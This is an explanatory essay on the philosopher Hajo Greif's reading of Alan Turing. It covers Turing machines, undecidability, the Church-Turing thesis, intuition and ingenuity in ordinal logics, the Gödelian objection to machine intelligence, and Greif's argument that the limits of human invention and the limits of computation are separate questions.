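# Hajo Greif on Alan Turing: machine intelligence, human invention and the limits of computation

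## Who Hajo Greif is and what Turing proved about computation

Hajo Greif is a philosopher at Warsaw University of Technology who works on the history and philosophy of computing, artificial intelligence (AI) and cognition. He writes often on Alan Turing (1912–1954), the British mathematician whose 1936 paper on computation became the founding text of computer science. Greif has a doctorate from the Technische Universität Darmstadt, according to *Hajo Greif*, a short biography from the Catholic University of Lublin (KUL). He worked in Graz, Klagenfurt and Munich before moving to Warsaw in 2018, and has held a permanent post there since June 2020, according to a career review on the site of UPJP2, a university in Kraków. From 2021 to 2023 he led a project on Turing and W. Ross Ashby, the British psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems. Poland's National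 Science Centre paid 767,130 złoty for the project, and Warsaw University of Technology's *Philosophy of Computing* lists Paweł Stacewicz and Adam Kubiak as his colleagues on it.

His papers on Turing begin with *Laws of Form and the Force of Function* (2012), which is about Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. *'The Action of the Brain'* (2017) is about Turing and Ashby. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, lists both papers. He later published *Invention, Intension and the Limits of Computation* (2020), *Analogue Models and Universal Machines* (2022), *Turing's Biological Philosophy* (2023) and, with Kubiak and Stacewicz, *Selection, growth and form* (2024).

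In the 2020 paper, Greif takes Turing's results as they stand, without claiming a new theorem, and asks what they imply about people and machines. Most of the disputes he enters depend on exactly what those results cover, so the logic needs explaining first.

### The human computer and the machine

In 1936, a computer was a person who did long calculations by hand. Businesses, government offices and research establishments employed thousands of them, as the philosopher Jack Copeland recounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997). Someone else had already broken each calculation into small arithmetical steps, so the computer needed patience but very little mathematics.

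Turing came to these people through a problem in logic. The German mathematician David Hilbert wanted a method for deciding, for any formula in a given logical system, whether it can be proved using the system's rules. Logicians still call this problem by its German name, the *Entscheidungsproblem*, or decision problem. Producing such a method would be enough to show that one exists. Turing suspected that there was none, which is much harder to prove because it requires a definition that covers every method anyone could propose.

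He got his definition by looking at what the human computer does. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, compared "a man in the process of computing a real number" to a very simple machine. He later called it a Logical Computing Machine, and everyone else calls it a Turing machine. It has four parts:

- a finite set of symbols, such as 0 and 1;
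- a finite set of states, which stand in for the person's state of mind at a given moment;
- a tape, the counterpart of the person's paper, which consists of squares that hold one symbol each and which never runs out;
- a transition rule, which fixes what happens next.

At any moment the machine scans one square. The symbol on that square and the machine's current state together determine the next move: print a symbol or erase one, shift one square left or right, and go into a new state. Nothing else ever happens. Turing's first example has four states and starts on a blank tape:

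| State | Scanned square | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blank | print 0, move right | 2 |
| 2 | blank | move right | 3 |
| 3 | blank | print 1, move right | 4 |
| 4 | blank | move right | 1 |

The machine prints 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on forever, on every other square. Turing kept the squares in between for rough notes, which more complicated machines need. With a binary point in front, the sequence is one third written in binary, so four lines of rules determine infinitely many digits. A number is computable in Turing's sense if some finite table of this kind generates all its digits. π is computable, but most real numbers are not, because the possible tables can be put in a numbered list and there are too many real numbers for any such list.

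In Greif's view, Turing's machine reproduces very little of the person it is modelled on. Calculating by rule uses a small part of what people can do, and Turing copied only the behaviour involved, meaning what the human computer writes down and when. He left out whatever goes on in the head that makes the writing possible, which is why the same calculation can run on paper, relays or silicon.

Greif's reading seems right on this point, even though Turing did refer to the mind. Andrew Hodges, Turing's biographer, notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* that the argument Turing put first appeals to the human computer's states of mind. But Hodges adds that this is only a mind following a rule, and in another of Turing's arguments the person works from written notes of instruction. If a written note can replace a state of mind, then the state serves in the argument only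 to mark where the person has got to in the calculation.

### One machine for every calculation

So far each task has its own machine. Turing next encoded each machine as a number. He wrote each line of its table as a string of letters, then replaced the letters with digits. The first line of the table above (state 1, blank, print 0, move right, state 2) becomes DADDCRDAA and then 313325311. Encoded this way, the whole table becomes a single 47-digit number, from which anyone can recover the table.

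All possible machines can therefore be put in one list, in order of size. A machine's description is also a string of symbols, so it can be written on another machine's tape. Turing designed a universal machine that starts with another machine's description on its tape and prints the same sequence that machine would have printed. The universal machine's own table stays the same whichever machine's description it is given. In today's terms, the description is a program and the universal machine is a computer, although no such computer existed in 1936.

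Turing also compared humans to machines, writing in 1948 that a man with paper, pencil and rubber who keeps to strict discipline is "in effect a universal machine", since he too can follow any table he is given. *In folly ripe. In reason rotten. Putting machine theology to rest* (2017) quotes this line alongside Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that Turing's machines are "humans who calculate".

### What no machine can decide

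Some programs finish and stop, and others run on for ever. It would be useful to have a program that could tell which are which. No such program is possible, and the usual proof is short. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, give it in roughly this form:

1. Suppose there is a program H that takes any program and any input, always gives an answer, and is always right about whether the program halts on that input.
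2. Use H to build a second program, Q. The input to Q is the text of some program P. Q runs H to find out whether P halts when P has its own text as input.
3. If the answer is yes, Q goes into an endless loop. If the answer is no, Q stops at once.
4. Now run Q on its own text. If Q halts on that input, H has answered yes, and so Q loops for ever. If Q does not halt, H has answered no, and so Q stops.
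5. Both cases are contradictions. Building Q out of H was routine, so the fault must lie in the supposition. There is no H.

Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument. It uses a grid with every program listed down the side and the same programs, as inputs, along the top. Each cell records whether that program halts or runs forever on that input. Q does the opposite of each entry on the diagonal, so it differs from the first program on the first input, from the second program on the second, and so on. Q would therefore be missing from a list that contains every program, which is a contradiction.

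This proof is not in Turing's 1936 paper, although textbooks often cite the paper as its source. As Hamkins and Nenu point out, the word "halt" does not occur in the paper, and Turing's machines run for ever by design. Stephen Kleene published the argument in 1952, and Martin Davis named the halting problem in 1958.

Turing's own theorem is closely related. He called a machine circle-free if it goes on producing digits forever and circular if it produces only finitely many. For example, a program that prints one more digit each time it finds another pair of primes two apart is circle-free if such pairs never run out and circular if they do. Suppose some machine could list all the circle-free programs. A second machine could then use the list to print a sequence that differs from the first program's output in the first digit, from the second program's output in the second digit, and so on.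 This second machine never stops producing digits, so its program must be on the list. But its output differs from that of every program on the list, which is a contradiction, so no machine can pick out all the circle-free programs.

Turing then showed that no machine can decide whether a given program will ever print a 0. This "printing problem" is essentially the halting problem, since one can alter any program to print a special mark just before it stops. Hamkins and Nenu conclude that it is reasonable to give Turing qualified credit for the halting problem, which seems right. Turing also used the printing problem to answer Hilbert. For each machine, he wrote a logical formula that is provable if and only if the machine ever prints a 0. A method for deciding provability would therefore also solve the printing problem, which no machine can do.

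These results rule out a single procedure that is right about every program, but they leave open whether one can settle if a particular program halts. One can confirm that a program halts by running it until it does, and one can spot a loop that repeats itself exactly. The hard cases are programs that run forever without repeating. Even then, for any one program and input, either a machine that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" gives the right answer, but there is no general way to tell which. The proof also assumes that H always answers and is never wrong, so it does not apply to a machine that sometimes errs or sometimes gives no answer.

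### The Church-Turing thesis

Turing's proof about Turing machines did not by itself answer Hilbert's question, which was about methods. To answer it, Turing also needed the claim that a Turing machine can calculate anything an effective method can. Logicians now call this claim the Church-Turing thesis, after Turing and the Princeton logician Alonzo Church.

"Effective" is a technical term here, and Copeland gives four conditions for a method to count as effective. The method consists of finitely many exact instructions. It produces the result in a finite number of steps if carried out without error. A person could, at least in principle, carry it out with only paper and pencil. It requires no insight, intuition or ingenuity from that person.

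The thesis can't be proved as a theorem, because one side of it is an informal notion, but the case for it is very strong. Church had put forward a quite different definition, in terms of functions that one can evaluate by repeated substitution, and published his own negative answer to Hilbert a few months before Turing. Turing then proved that the two definitions pick out exactly the same functions. This agreement is some evidence for the thesis, though in principle both definitions could share a flaw. The logician Kurt Gödel found Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory" and seems to have been persuaded only when he saw Turing's. Turing had also analysed what a human computer can do at a single step and described a machine that does all of it.

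That argument also limits the thesis to what a person can calculate by following rules, because Turing defended it with premises about people, such as the limits of human memory. Copeland insists on this reading. There is some evidence for a wider one. In his 1937 review, Church referred to any computing machine of finite size with working parts of finite size, and Turing himself wrote in 1939 that one may take "purely mechanical process" literally, as a process that a machine could carry out. Still, the 1936 argument does not support a claim about every machine that could be built, because a premise about what a clerk can remember has no bearing on what some unfamiliar physical process might do.

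The thesis is also not a claim about human thought as a whole. The fourth condition excludes insight from the *method*, but a machine may still be able to reach a result that people reach by insight. For example, a logician may see at a glance that a formula of elementary logic is true under all circumstances, and a clerk who uses a truth table to check every combination of true and false will reach the same verdict without insight. The thesis does not settle whether all of mathematics is like this.

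### The oracle, and two questions

In 1939, in work that grew out of his doctorate under Church, Turing considered what lay beyond the limit he had found. He imagined an oracle, a device that solves problems no Turing machine can solve, and considered machines that could use it during a calculation. He said only of its nature that "it cannot be a machine", and scholars disagree over whether such a device could exist.

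In the same work, Turing remarked on intuition, by which he meant judging something true without a conscious chain of reasoning, and on ingenuity, which helps intuition by finding suitable steps. His definition of computation had left out both. Eighty-seven years later, *On AI and Progress in Mathematics* (2026) still treats it as an open question whether machines can learn all of intuition.

Turing's theorems don't settle what he thought machines could do beyond the work of a clerk, or whether human abilities, above all invention in mathematics, mark a limit to what machines can do. In *Invention, Intension and the Extension of the Computational Analogy*, a short forerunner of the 2020 paper, Greif argues that one has to work out the limits of human inventiveness and the limits of computation separately, and that how the two are related is still open. He thinks it is much too quick to conclude,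 as people often do, that machines cannot invent because computation is rule-following and invention is not.

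## Turing on intuition, ingenuity and machines that make mistakes

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent theory with clearly specified axioms and enough arithmetic leaves some true statements about numbers unproved. In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), Turing recalled that some logicians had previously hoped to replace every intuitive judgement in mathematics with formal rules. He examined how far adding axioms could remedy the incompleteness Gödel had found. He also divided mathematical reasoning into intuition, which is judging without conscious reasoning, and ingenuity, which is arranging the steps of a proof so that each one is easy to judge. He noted that intuitive judgements are often right but not always.

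### Adding axioms to a theory

Take a theory T, for example the usual axioms for the whole numbers together with rules of proof. T is consistent if nobody can derive a contradiction such as 0 = 1 from it. One can encode proofs as numbers, much as Turing encoded machines, so "no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1 from T" is itself a statement about numbers. Call it Con(T). Gödel showed that T cannot prove Con(T) unless T is inconsistent. But someone who trusts T's axioms has good reason to accept Con(T) too, and can add it as a new axiom. The larger theory has the same kind of gap, so one can repeat the step:

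- T₀ is T.
- T₁ is T₀ plus Con(T₀).
- T₂ is T₁ plus Con(T₁), and so on.
- U is all of these theories taken together.
- V is U plus Con(U), and the series continues from there.

Mathematicians count the stages with ordinals, numbers that carry on past all the finite ones, and so Turing called these systems ordinal logics.

Writing down Con(T) takes no insight, since a machine can produce it from a description of T. Accepting it as true takes intuition, because T cannot prove it and a proof in a stronger theory only raises the question of whether to trust that theory. Ingenuity is for finding proofs once the theory is fixed. Euclid, for example, proved that there are infinitely many primes by multiplying together all the primes on a supposedly complete list and adding one. Thinking of that step takes ingenuity, but a machine can instead generate every proof in order of length until it reaches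 the right one. In Turing's words, "ingenuity is replaced by patience". Cooper (2012), in *The Incomputable Alan Turing*, likewise takes ingenuity to be what a clever program can do, and intuition to be something else.

Turing also proved that the series reaches surprisingly far. Take any true statement of the form "every number has property P", where one can check each number by calculation. Some version of the series proves it by stage V. But a machine needs a recipe for generating the theories that make up U, and Turing's proof uses a recipe with the statement built into it:

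1. At step n, check whether every number up to n has property P.
2. If so, put Tₙ into U as usual.
3. If some number fails, put V itself into U.

We now reason inside V. Suppose some number lacks P. Then U contains V, which has Con(U) as an axiom, so U proves its own consistency and, by Gödel's theorem, is inconsistent. This contradicts the axiom Con(U), so every number must have P.

The proof is valid, but it gives no new way to find out whether the statement is true. The recipe produces a proper series only if every number has P, so one must already know that they all do to trust it. Turing saw the problem and wrote that he had "eliminated not intuition but ingenuity".

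In the forerunner to his 2020 paper, Greif treats mathematical intuition and invention "as one package" for the sake of argument. Turing's example shows that intuition can be needed even when invention is not. A routine procedure writes down Con(T), so nobody has to invent it, but accepting it still takes intuition.

### From intuition to initiative

Around 1940 Turing discussed these ideas in letters to Max Newman, the Cambridge mathematician whose lectures had introduced him to Hilbert's problem. *The Mathematical Objection* (Copeland, 2008) quotes the letters at length. Newman had suggested that formal logic is about finding proofs that a machine can check. Turing replied that the machine need not be fixed. Different machines allow different sets of proofs, and by choosing a suitable one, which takes intuition, a mathematician can bring what is provable closer to what is true.

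Copeland calls this the multi-machine picture. A mathematician working within T₀ is in effect one proof-producing machine, and becomes another on accepting Con(T₀). Turing's 1936 paper contains a hint of the same idea, where he described a sequence of digits that no single machine can compute. He wrote that, as far as anyone knew, people might still be able to work out any number of its digits if they found "an essentially new method" whenever the old one stopped working.

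Scholars disagree about whether Turing thought that intuition was beyond machines. Hodges suggests that he was open to the idea in 1939 and dropped it in about 1941, after seeing what mechanical methods could do in wartime codebreaking. Copeland finds no textual evidence for such a change, and quotes Peter Hilton, a friend and fellow codebreaker, who remarked that Turing must have concealed it very effectively. Hodges offers the date only as a guess, and Copeland seems right about the lack of evidence in the surviving texts.

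However, Stacewicz, Kubiak and Greif (2024) point out in *Was Turing a (Computational) Mechanist?* that Turing's vocabulary changed from "intuition" in 1939 to "initiative" in his 1948 report to the National Physical Laboratory. They describe intuition as passive, for example seeing that an axiom is true. Initiative is active. It involves making choices and trying things out, and it can go wrong.

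In his 1948 report, Turing held that intelligence needs both discipline and initiative. A machine has discipline if it carries out whatever program it receives. Turing called initiative the "residue", and *Informal Physical Reasoning Processes* (2016) quotes him on how researchers should study it in people and "try and copy" it in machines. He thought it consisted largely of search, which he divided into three kinds. Stacewicz and colleagues summarise these as intellectual search, which includes reformulating problems; genetical search, by trial and error; and cultural search, which draws on what others know.

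Stacewicz and colleagues count both intuition and initiative as non-mechanical, which seems too strong for initiative. They argue that Turing never meant the universal machine to search actively, but a universal machine can run any program, including one that searches. The only things a fixed program cannot supply for itself are chance and feedback from the outside world. They have better reason to reject the view, which they find in Copeland's earlier work, that Turing took the brain to be equivalent to a universal machine with an oracle. Turing never said so, and Cooper considers oracles tangential even to the 1939 discussion of intuition.

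### The mathematical objection

Gödel himself concluded in a 1939 lecture that a machine will never be able to replace the human mind, according to Big Questions Online's *What Did Turing Establish About the Limits of Computers* (2013). The American logician Emil Post had anticipated the argument in 1921, and the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose later made it famous. Turing called it the mathematical objection. It is easiest to follow with a single sentence, G:

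> This machine will never affirm this sentence.

Here "this machine" stands for the full description of some program that answers mathematical questions, and one can write G as a statement about numbers. If the machine affirms G, G is false and the machine has made a mistake. If it never affirms G, G is true and the machine has missed a truth. So a machine that makes no mistakes will never affirm G. A person who follows this reasoning can affirm G, and therefore seems to know something the machine cannot.

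Turing's short answer, in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, was that nobody has proved that the human intellect is free of such limits. If a mathematician's name replaces the machine's in G, that mathematician can't correctly affirm the sentence, although everyone else can.

The reasoning also has a gap. The person knows that G is true only if they know that the machine never errs. The argument establishes only that if the machine never errs, then G is true, and a machine with enough arithmetic can prove that as well. One may be able to check that a simple machine's rules are sound, but that looks hopeless for anything as complicated as a mathematician's brain. Gödel came to accept that his theorem alone does not rule out a theorem-proving machine equivalent to mathematical intuition. In a 1972 note that Copeland quotes, he allowed that such a machine may exist, although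 nobody could prove the equivalence.

A machine, and not only a human, can find the sentence that another machine misses. *Informal Physical Reasoning Processes* gives the general result that, for certain sets of numbers, a computable function takes any program that lists only members of the set and returns a member that the program has left out. A second machine can therefore outdo the first, as Turing pointed out in 1950 when he wrote that there might be people cleverer than any given machine, but "there might be other machines cleverer again".

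Penrose also admitted in *Shadows of the Mind* that his version of the argument applies to oracle machines "almost without change". Copeland shows that the argument can then be repeated against any claim that the mind can solve some definite range of problems. It therefore gives no special reason to prefer a non-mechanical theory of the mind.

### Fair play for machines

Turing's fuller reply, which he gave in a 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society, drops the assumption that the machine never errs. *Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots* (Estrada, 2018) quotes the passage in full because readers so often overlook it. Turing argued that a machine that must always be right will sometimes have to give no answer, but that one could instead let it give an occasional wrong one. Mathematicians also blunder when they try new techniques, he said, and people readily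 give them another chance. He concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". He repeated the point in his 1948 report, quoted in *Beyond Turing Machines* (2009), where he wrote that the argument from Gödel's theorem depends on "the condition that the machine must not make errors", which he said intelligence does not require.

A machine that may make mistakes can affirm G. It will be wrong about G, but it may be right about many other things, and the theorem does not limit how many.

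In 1950, Turing distinguished errors of functioning, such as those caused by a broken part, from errors of conclusion, which a machine can make while following its program exactly. Suppose a program tests whether n² + n + 41 is prime, finds that it is for every n from 0 to 39, and concludes that it always is. Every part has worked as intended, but the conclusion is false because n = 40 gives 1681, which is 41 × 41.

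Turing thought that machines would come by such errors through learning. In 1947 he imagined a machine that changed its own instructions until they had "altered out of all recognition". *Passed the Turing Test* (Gonçalves, 2024) stresses that Turing wanted human-like fallibility to be a by-product of learning, so nobody would have to coach the machine to make mistakes. In the 1950 paper Turing explained that learnt processes never give completely certain results, since "if they did they could not be unlearnt". In a talk in about 1951 he called the danger of mistakes "an unavoidable corollary" of a mathematician's power to hit upon entirely new methods. He also recommended giving the machine a random element.

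### Gödel's charge and the machine that changes

In 1972 Gödel published a short note accusing Turing of a "philosophical error". He took Turing's 1936 paper to argue that mental procedures cannot go beyond mechanical ones, and objected that the mind is "not static, but constantly developing". He argued that people understand abstract terms more precisely as they use them, and keep forming new ones. The number of states of mind is finite at each stage, but it might grow without limit. Gödel's example was set theory, where mathematicians propose ever stronger axioms about infinite sets. He conceded that nobody understood the process well enough to turn it into a definite procedure.

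The charge seems to miss its target. Turing's 1936 argument was about calculating by fixed rules, and by 1940 he was describing mathematicians who move from one machine to another. Chen (2022), in *Intuition and Ingenuity*, also finds no error in Turing and thinks that the two men's views complement each other. He points out that Turing never denied that there could be infinitely many states of mind. Turing supposed only that the number one needs to take into account is finite, because a person can write more symbols on the tape instead of entering a more complicated state. In Chen's view, the two men really differ over whether written symbols can always replace the understanding of an abstract concept, which Gödel doubted.

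The logician Stephen Kleene called Gödel's idea "pie in the sky", because an algorithm needs instructions that someone can state in full beforehand. Chen replies that Gödel did not dispute Turing's definition of an algorithm and was asking whether there are effective procedures of another kind. What seems the most important criticism came from Hao Wang, the logician who recorded Gödel's views, who argued that even if the mind keeps developing, its stages might follow one another in a computable way. A single larger machine could then pass through them all.

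This is also a problem for Turing's appeal to learning. Copeland reads Turing's reply as applying the multi-machine picture to the mind, so that each stage of a mind is equivalent to some Turing machine and learning leads from one to the next. He credits the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini with stressing the role of self-modified instructions in this process. On this reading, the reply needs a machine that is enhanced over time. Suppose G is about the program as it stands on Monday. By Tuesday the program has changed, and the new version can correctly affirm G. But if a rule fixed in advance determines all the changes, and nothing comes in from outside, one program generates the whole history. That program has its own version of G, which no later stage can affirm without error. Gödel made much the same point to Wang about a series of ever better machines, saying that if the general plan is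 mechanical, one machine can sum up the whole series.

So learning helps only if something comes from outside the program, such as a teacher, the environment or chance. *Beyond Turing Machines* relies on the environment and argues that no predefined Turing machine can model certain reasoning systems that interact with their surroundings. Turing relied on teachers as well. In 1947 he pointed out that human mathematicians are also trained for a long time and that few of them add much to what they were taught, which was his answer to the objection that the credit belongs to the machine's teacher.

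Copeland suggests that Turing might have appealed to chance. If people could in principle settle every mathematical question, then no computable rule could lead from each stage of the mind to the next, and random events might supply the uncomputable steps. This doesn't seem to work. Suppose a machine that tosses coins answers every question of some kind correctly with a probability above one half. An ordinary machine can find the same answers by trying all possible sequences of tosses, longer and longer, until sequences with a combined probability above one half give the same answer. Chance can make a machine's history uncomputable, but it does not let the machine reliably answer questions that ordinary machines cannot.

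It is also doubtful that Turing believed people could settle every question. Copeland finds cautious signs of this belief in Turing's remarks from 1936, 1948 and about 1951. But in 1948 Turing was stating an objection he wanted to answer, and in 1936 he said only that nothing known at the time ruled the possibility out. The talk of about 1951 is better evidence, because there he says in his own voice that a mathematician would be able to answer questions that a given machine could not.

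### How much permission to err achieves

A simple program shows how little intelligence it takes to avoid the theorem's limit. Given any other program, it first answers "runs forever", then runs that program and changes its answer to "halts" if the program stops. Its last answer is always right, even though no infallible machine can decide in general which programs halt. It makes mistakes and corrects them, but nobody would call it intelligent. Someone who sees the answer "runs forever" also cannot tell whether it is final.

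Turing's 1947 slogan is also too strong. The theorem shows that an infallible machine must leave some questions unanswered, but a mathematician who publishes only what he has proved also leaves some unanswered. New methods need not lead to published mistakes. In his letters to Newman, Turing described how people find proofs by "hitting on one and then checking up to see that it is right". A machine could work the same way, guessing freely but announcing only what passes the check. It would never announce its own G, but it could still find many new and surprising proofs.

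New axioms are different, because a checker that works by the rules of T can't establish Con(T). Anyone who accepts Con(T) takes a risk that no proof in T can remove, so Turing's link between new methods and possible error is strongest here. This affects how we should read recent evidence about machine intuition. *On AI and Progress in Mathematics* suggests that learned provers, programs trained to find proofs, show that machines can learn part of intuition. A trained sense of which step looks promising does resemble a judgement made without conscious reasoning, but a prover that searches for proofs within a fixed system is mostly doing what Turing called ingenuity. A machine with a good record of telling which new axioms are safe to accept would be more direct evidence of intuition.

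## Greif's argument that human and machine limits are separate questions

Some critics of AI hold that people have abilities no computer could have. Greif questions the reasoning behind this view in *Invention, Intension and the Limits of Computation*, a June 2020 manuscript written for the journal *Minds and Machines*. PhilPeople lists no published version.

One of the critics Greif has in mind is the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued in *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992) that computers need knowledge in a formal form, whereas much of what people know is informal and depends on intuition and on having a body. For example, a driver who slows down for a bend is usually not applying a rule he could state.

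John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) is about understanding. Searle imagined himself in a room, following English instructions for matching Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions and get back answers as good as a native speaker's, yet Searle understands no Chinese. He argued that a computer following the same instructions would understand no more than he does.

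In *The Shape of Actions* (1998), Harry Collins and Martin Kusch distinguished actions that people perform in much the same way each time, such as a salute on parade, from actions that vary with the situation, such as greeting a friend. They thought machines could imitate even very complicated behaviour of the first kind, but would lack the understanding of an action's purpose that is needed to vary it appropriately.

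Greif calls this position anti-computationalism and finds two claims in it: that some human abilities are not computation, and that there are limits in principle on how far machines can reproduce those abilities. He thinks the two claims are linked mainly by definitions. If a machine is by definition something that only computes, and computation is by definition what a Turing machine does, then it follows without any investigation that machines cannot reproduce anything else in the mind.

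Greif starts from Copeland's remark in *The Broad Conception of Computation* (1997) that human and machine computation need not have the same limits. He extends this question from human calculation to include human invention.

Greif also separates what people and machines do when they compute from what they are. An abacus and a pocket calculator are different sorts of thing, but both can add. Critics therefore can't conclude, as they often do, that brains and computers must be doing different things because they are different sorts of thing.

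### Same results and same procedure

Suppose one person adds up the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time. Another notices that the numbers form 50 pairs that each add up to 101, and multiplies 50 by 101. Both get 5,050. (The example is not Greif's.) The two methods are extensionally equivalent, meaning that they give the same results for the same inputs, because 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 for every whole number n. They are not intensionally identical, because they are different procedures. One matching answer is not enough for extensional equivalence, since a program that always prints 5,050 is right only for n = 100.

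The distinction goes back to the German logician Gottlob Frege, who pointed out that "morning star" and "evening star" present the same planet in different ways. Greif takes the mathematical version from the logician Solomon Feferman, who counts two rules with all the same values as different unless people recognise them as the same rule.

Greif argues that a machine can match what a person does without intensional identity, meaning that it need not do it the same way. Neurons work continuously and digital circuits work in discrete steps, so they often have to approach a task differently to reach the same result. Different systems may produce different results if they get exactly the same instructions. For example, a program that runs on one computer may need patches on another and be useless on a third. If computing required doing it the way humans do, no electronic computer could compute.

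These are good reasons not to demand the same hardware, but weaker reasons not to demand the same procedure. A clerk and a computer can both add the numbers one at a time, and on Feferman's criterion they are then following the same rule, even though their hardware differs. Greif describes Turing's analogy between clerk and machine as extensional, but Turing's machine can copy the clerk's written steps as well as the final answer. Greif allows for a weaker intensional identity, where one logical calculus describes the same process in a nervous system and in a computer, but he thinks it would be very hard to establish.

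None of this would persuade Searle, because the Chinese room already gives the right answers. He grants extensional equivalence from the start and denies that it amounts to understanding. Greif objects that Searle wants the machine to be the same type of system as a human being, with human psychological states, and that the term "intensional" implies no such requirement. Greif thereby rejects Searle's demand but does not answer his argument. He also overstates the demand, because Searle allowed that something other than a human brain might understand if it had the same causal powers.

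If the question is only which problems a machine can solve, Greif can fairly leave Searle aside, because a proof is correct whether or not its author understood it. But Greif defines strong AI as machines that have a significant part of the abilities otherwise specific to humans, at or near the human level, and he includes consciousness among the possible abilities. Searle disputes that the right output is enough for consciousness, so Greif still needs to answer him on that part of strong AI. The claims of Dreyfus, Collins and Kusch are easier to test, since many of them amount to predictions that machines will fail at things anyone can observe.

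### How free is mathematical invention?

Greif next looks at possible limits on the human side, using mathematics as his example because the theory of computation began there. He compares three schools from the early twentieth-century dispute over the foundations of mathematics:

- Logicists, such as Frege and Bertrand Russell, held that all mathematical concepts reduce to a few self-evident axioms of logic. People discover these axioms, so there is little room for invention.
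- Formalists, led by David Hilbert, treated mathematics as a system of signs. People may choose the signs freely, but the rules for using them must express necessary forms of reasoning and must never lead to a contradiction.
- Intuitionists, led by the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, held that mathematical objects exist only in the mind, which creates them. Greif takes them to recognise almost no limits in principle beyond the basic number concepts and elementary arithmetic.

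The forerunner presents only two views. In one, people form ideas freely but then have to test them. Greif's example is the chemist August Kekulé, who claimed that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a dream. In the other, nearly all mathematical principles are human inventions.

Greif's account of intuitionism leaves out how much of ordinary mathematics Brouwer gave up. Brouwer rejected the law of excluded middle, according to which every statement is either true or false. Take the question whether an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. The usual proof looks at √2 to the power √2. If that number is rational, it is the example. If it is irrational, raise it to the power √2 again and the result is 2, which is rational. One of the two examples must work, but the proof does not reveal which, so an intuitionist rejects it and asks for a definite case. (Other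 proofs supply one.)

This also puts intuitionism closer to computation than Greif suggests. In the standard formal version of intuitionist arithmetic, a proof that every number n is related in some given way to a number m yields a program that computes such an m from n. Classical proofs don't always allow this. Brouwer himself thought that no formal system could capture mathematics, which supports Greif's reading of him, but the freedom to create objects is only one part of Brouwer's position.

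A more basic difficulty is that whether people invent or discover an axiom does not settle whether a machine could come up with it. Greif more or less says so in the forerunner, where he writes that the consequences for computer models follow by association rather than by logic.

### Whether machines could go beyond Turing's limit

In discussing machine limits, Greif considers Turing's oracle. Turing wrote that the oracle cannot be a machine, but also that with its help "we could form a new kind of machine". According to Greif, Hodges's reading is that machines can compute only what is Turing-computable, so an oracle, if one exists, is something other than a machine, while Copeland's is that an oracle could be part of a real machine, which would then go beyond Turing's limit. Greif leaves open whether such hypercomputation is possible.

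In *Limits to Computability*, Cockshott, Cottrell and colleagues side against hypercomputation. They think Turing's results limit computation as fundamentally as the laws of physics limit material things. That is a claim about nature, so it needs evidence beyond Turing's theorems. But a hypercomputer would be hard to recognise, because at any point it would have given only finitely many answers, and an ordinary program could have read the same answers from a stored table. We would also need a well-tested physical theory that explains why the device keeps giving correct answers.

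In 1980 Robin Gandy, who had been Turing's student, proposed what he called Thesis M: "What can be calculated by a machine is computable". Gandy wanted to cover machines that work in ways a clerk cannot, above all by doing many things at once. Greif points out that scholars word the thesis differently. In Copeland's version, a Turing machine can calculate whatever any machine can. In Hodges's version, anything a machine can do is computable, a wording that Greif thinks need not restrict computation to Turing's kind.

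Greif seems to be wrong about parallel processing. He writes that the analogy with a human computer disallows it, and gives this as an example of a strict limit on machines of Turing's kind. But one processor can imitate a hundred by carrying out a step for each in turn. If ten people each add up ten of the numbers from 1 to 100 and then combine their totals, they may finish sooner than one person would, but they get the same answer. Gandy proved that a broad class of parallel machines can compute only what a Turing machine can. The parallel and serial methods give the same results by different steps, so in Greif's terms they are extensionally equivalent but not intensionally identical.

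### The four hypotheses

Greif combines the views of invention with the readings of the oracle to get four hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Human invention | Machines | Strong AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| h.1 | No limits in principle (intuitionism) | Can go beyond Turing's limit | Possible, but needs some kind of oracle and has to match nearly unlimited human inventiveness |
| h.2 | No limits in principle (intuitionism) | Cannot go beyond Turing's limit | No machine can achieve it, though people might invent other methods that do not use machines |
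| h.3 | Limited (logicism or formalism) | Cannot go beyond Turing's limit | Any AI stays within Turing's limit and the limits on invention, which are probably stricter for machines than for people |
| h.4 | Limited (logicism or formalism) | Can go beyond Turing's limit | Possible, but not with a Turing machine |

Greif changed his mind about h.3 within a few months. In the earlier paper, h.3 ruled out strong AI, but in the longer one he says the limits are "probably but not necessarily" stricter for machines than for humans.

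The table supports his main point, because each view of invention is consistent with either reading of the oracle. But the two questions are partly connected. A human being is a physical system, so whatever people can do, some physical system can do. Anyone who accepts h.2 has to explain why no artefact could do the same. Greif ranks h.2 among the least plausible options in the forerunner.

The table also barely covers the possibility that everything people do in mathematics, including invention, is Turing-computable. An ordinary computer could then match any mathematician in principle. Greif mentions this only as an extreme version of h.3, but it also fits with the idea that people invent mathematics without any fixed boundary. In h.1 and h.2 Greif pairs unlimited invention with parts of the mind that are not Turing-computable, but unlimited invention does not imply such parts, since even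 a short program can print new prime numbers for ever.

### What the mechanistic account adds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* points out that one has to know what counts as computing in a physical system before testing whether the mind computes. Greif favours the mechanistic account, which Gualtiero Piccinini and others developed. On this account, a physical system computes if it has the function of processing states by rules, whatever it is made of. The states may be marks on a tape, the positions of switches or the activity of neurons.

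On the mechanistic account, an object computes only if it has parts whose function is to process states by rules. A stone has no such parts, so it does not compute. Without this kind of restriction, the definition could become too broad. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam had argued that on a loose enough definition every object carries out every computation, which would make it trivial to say that the brain computes.

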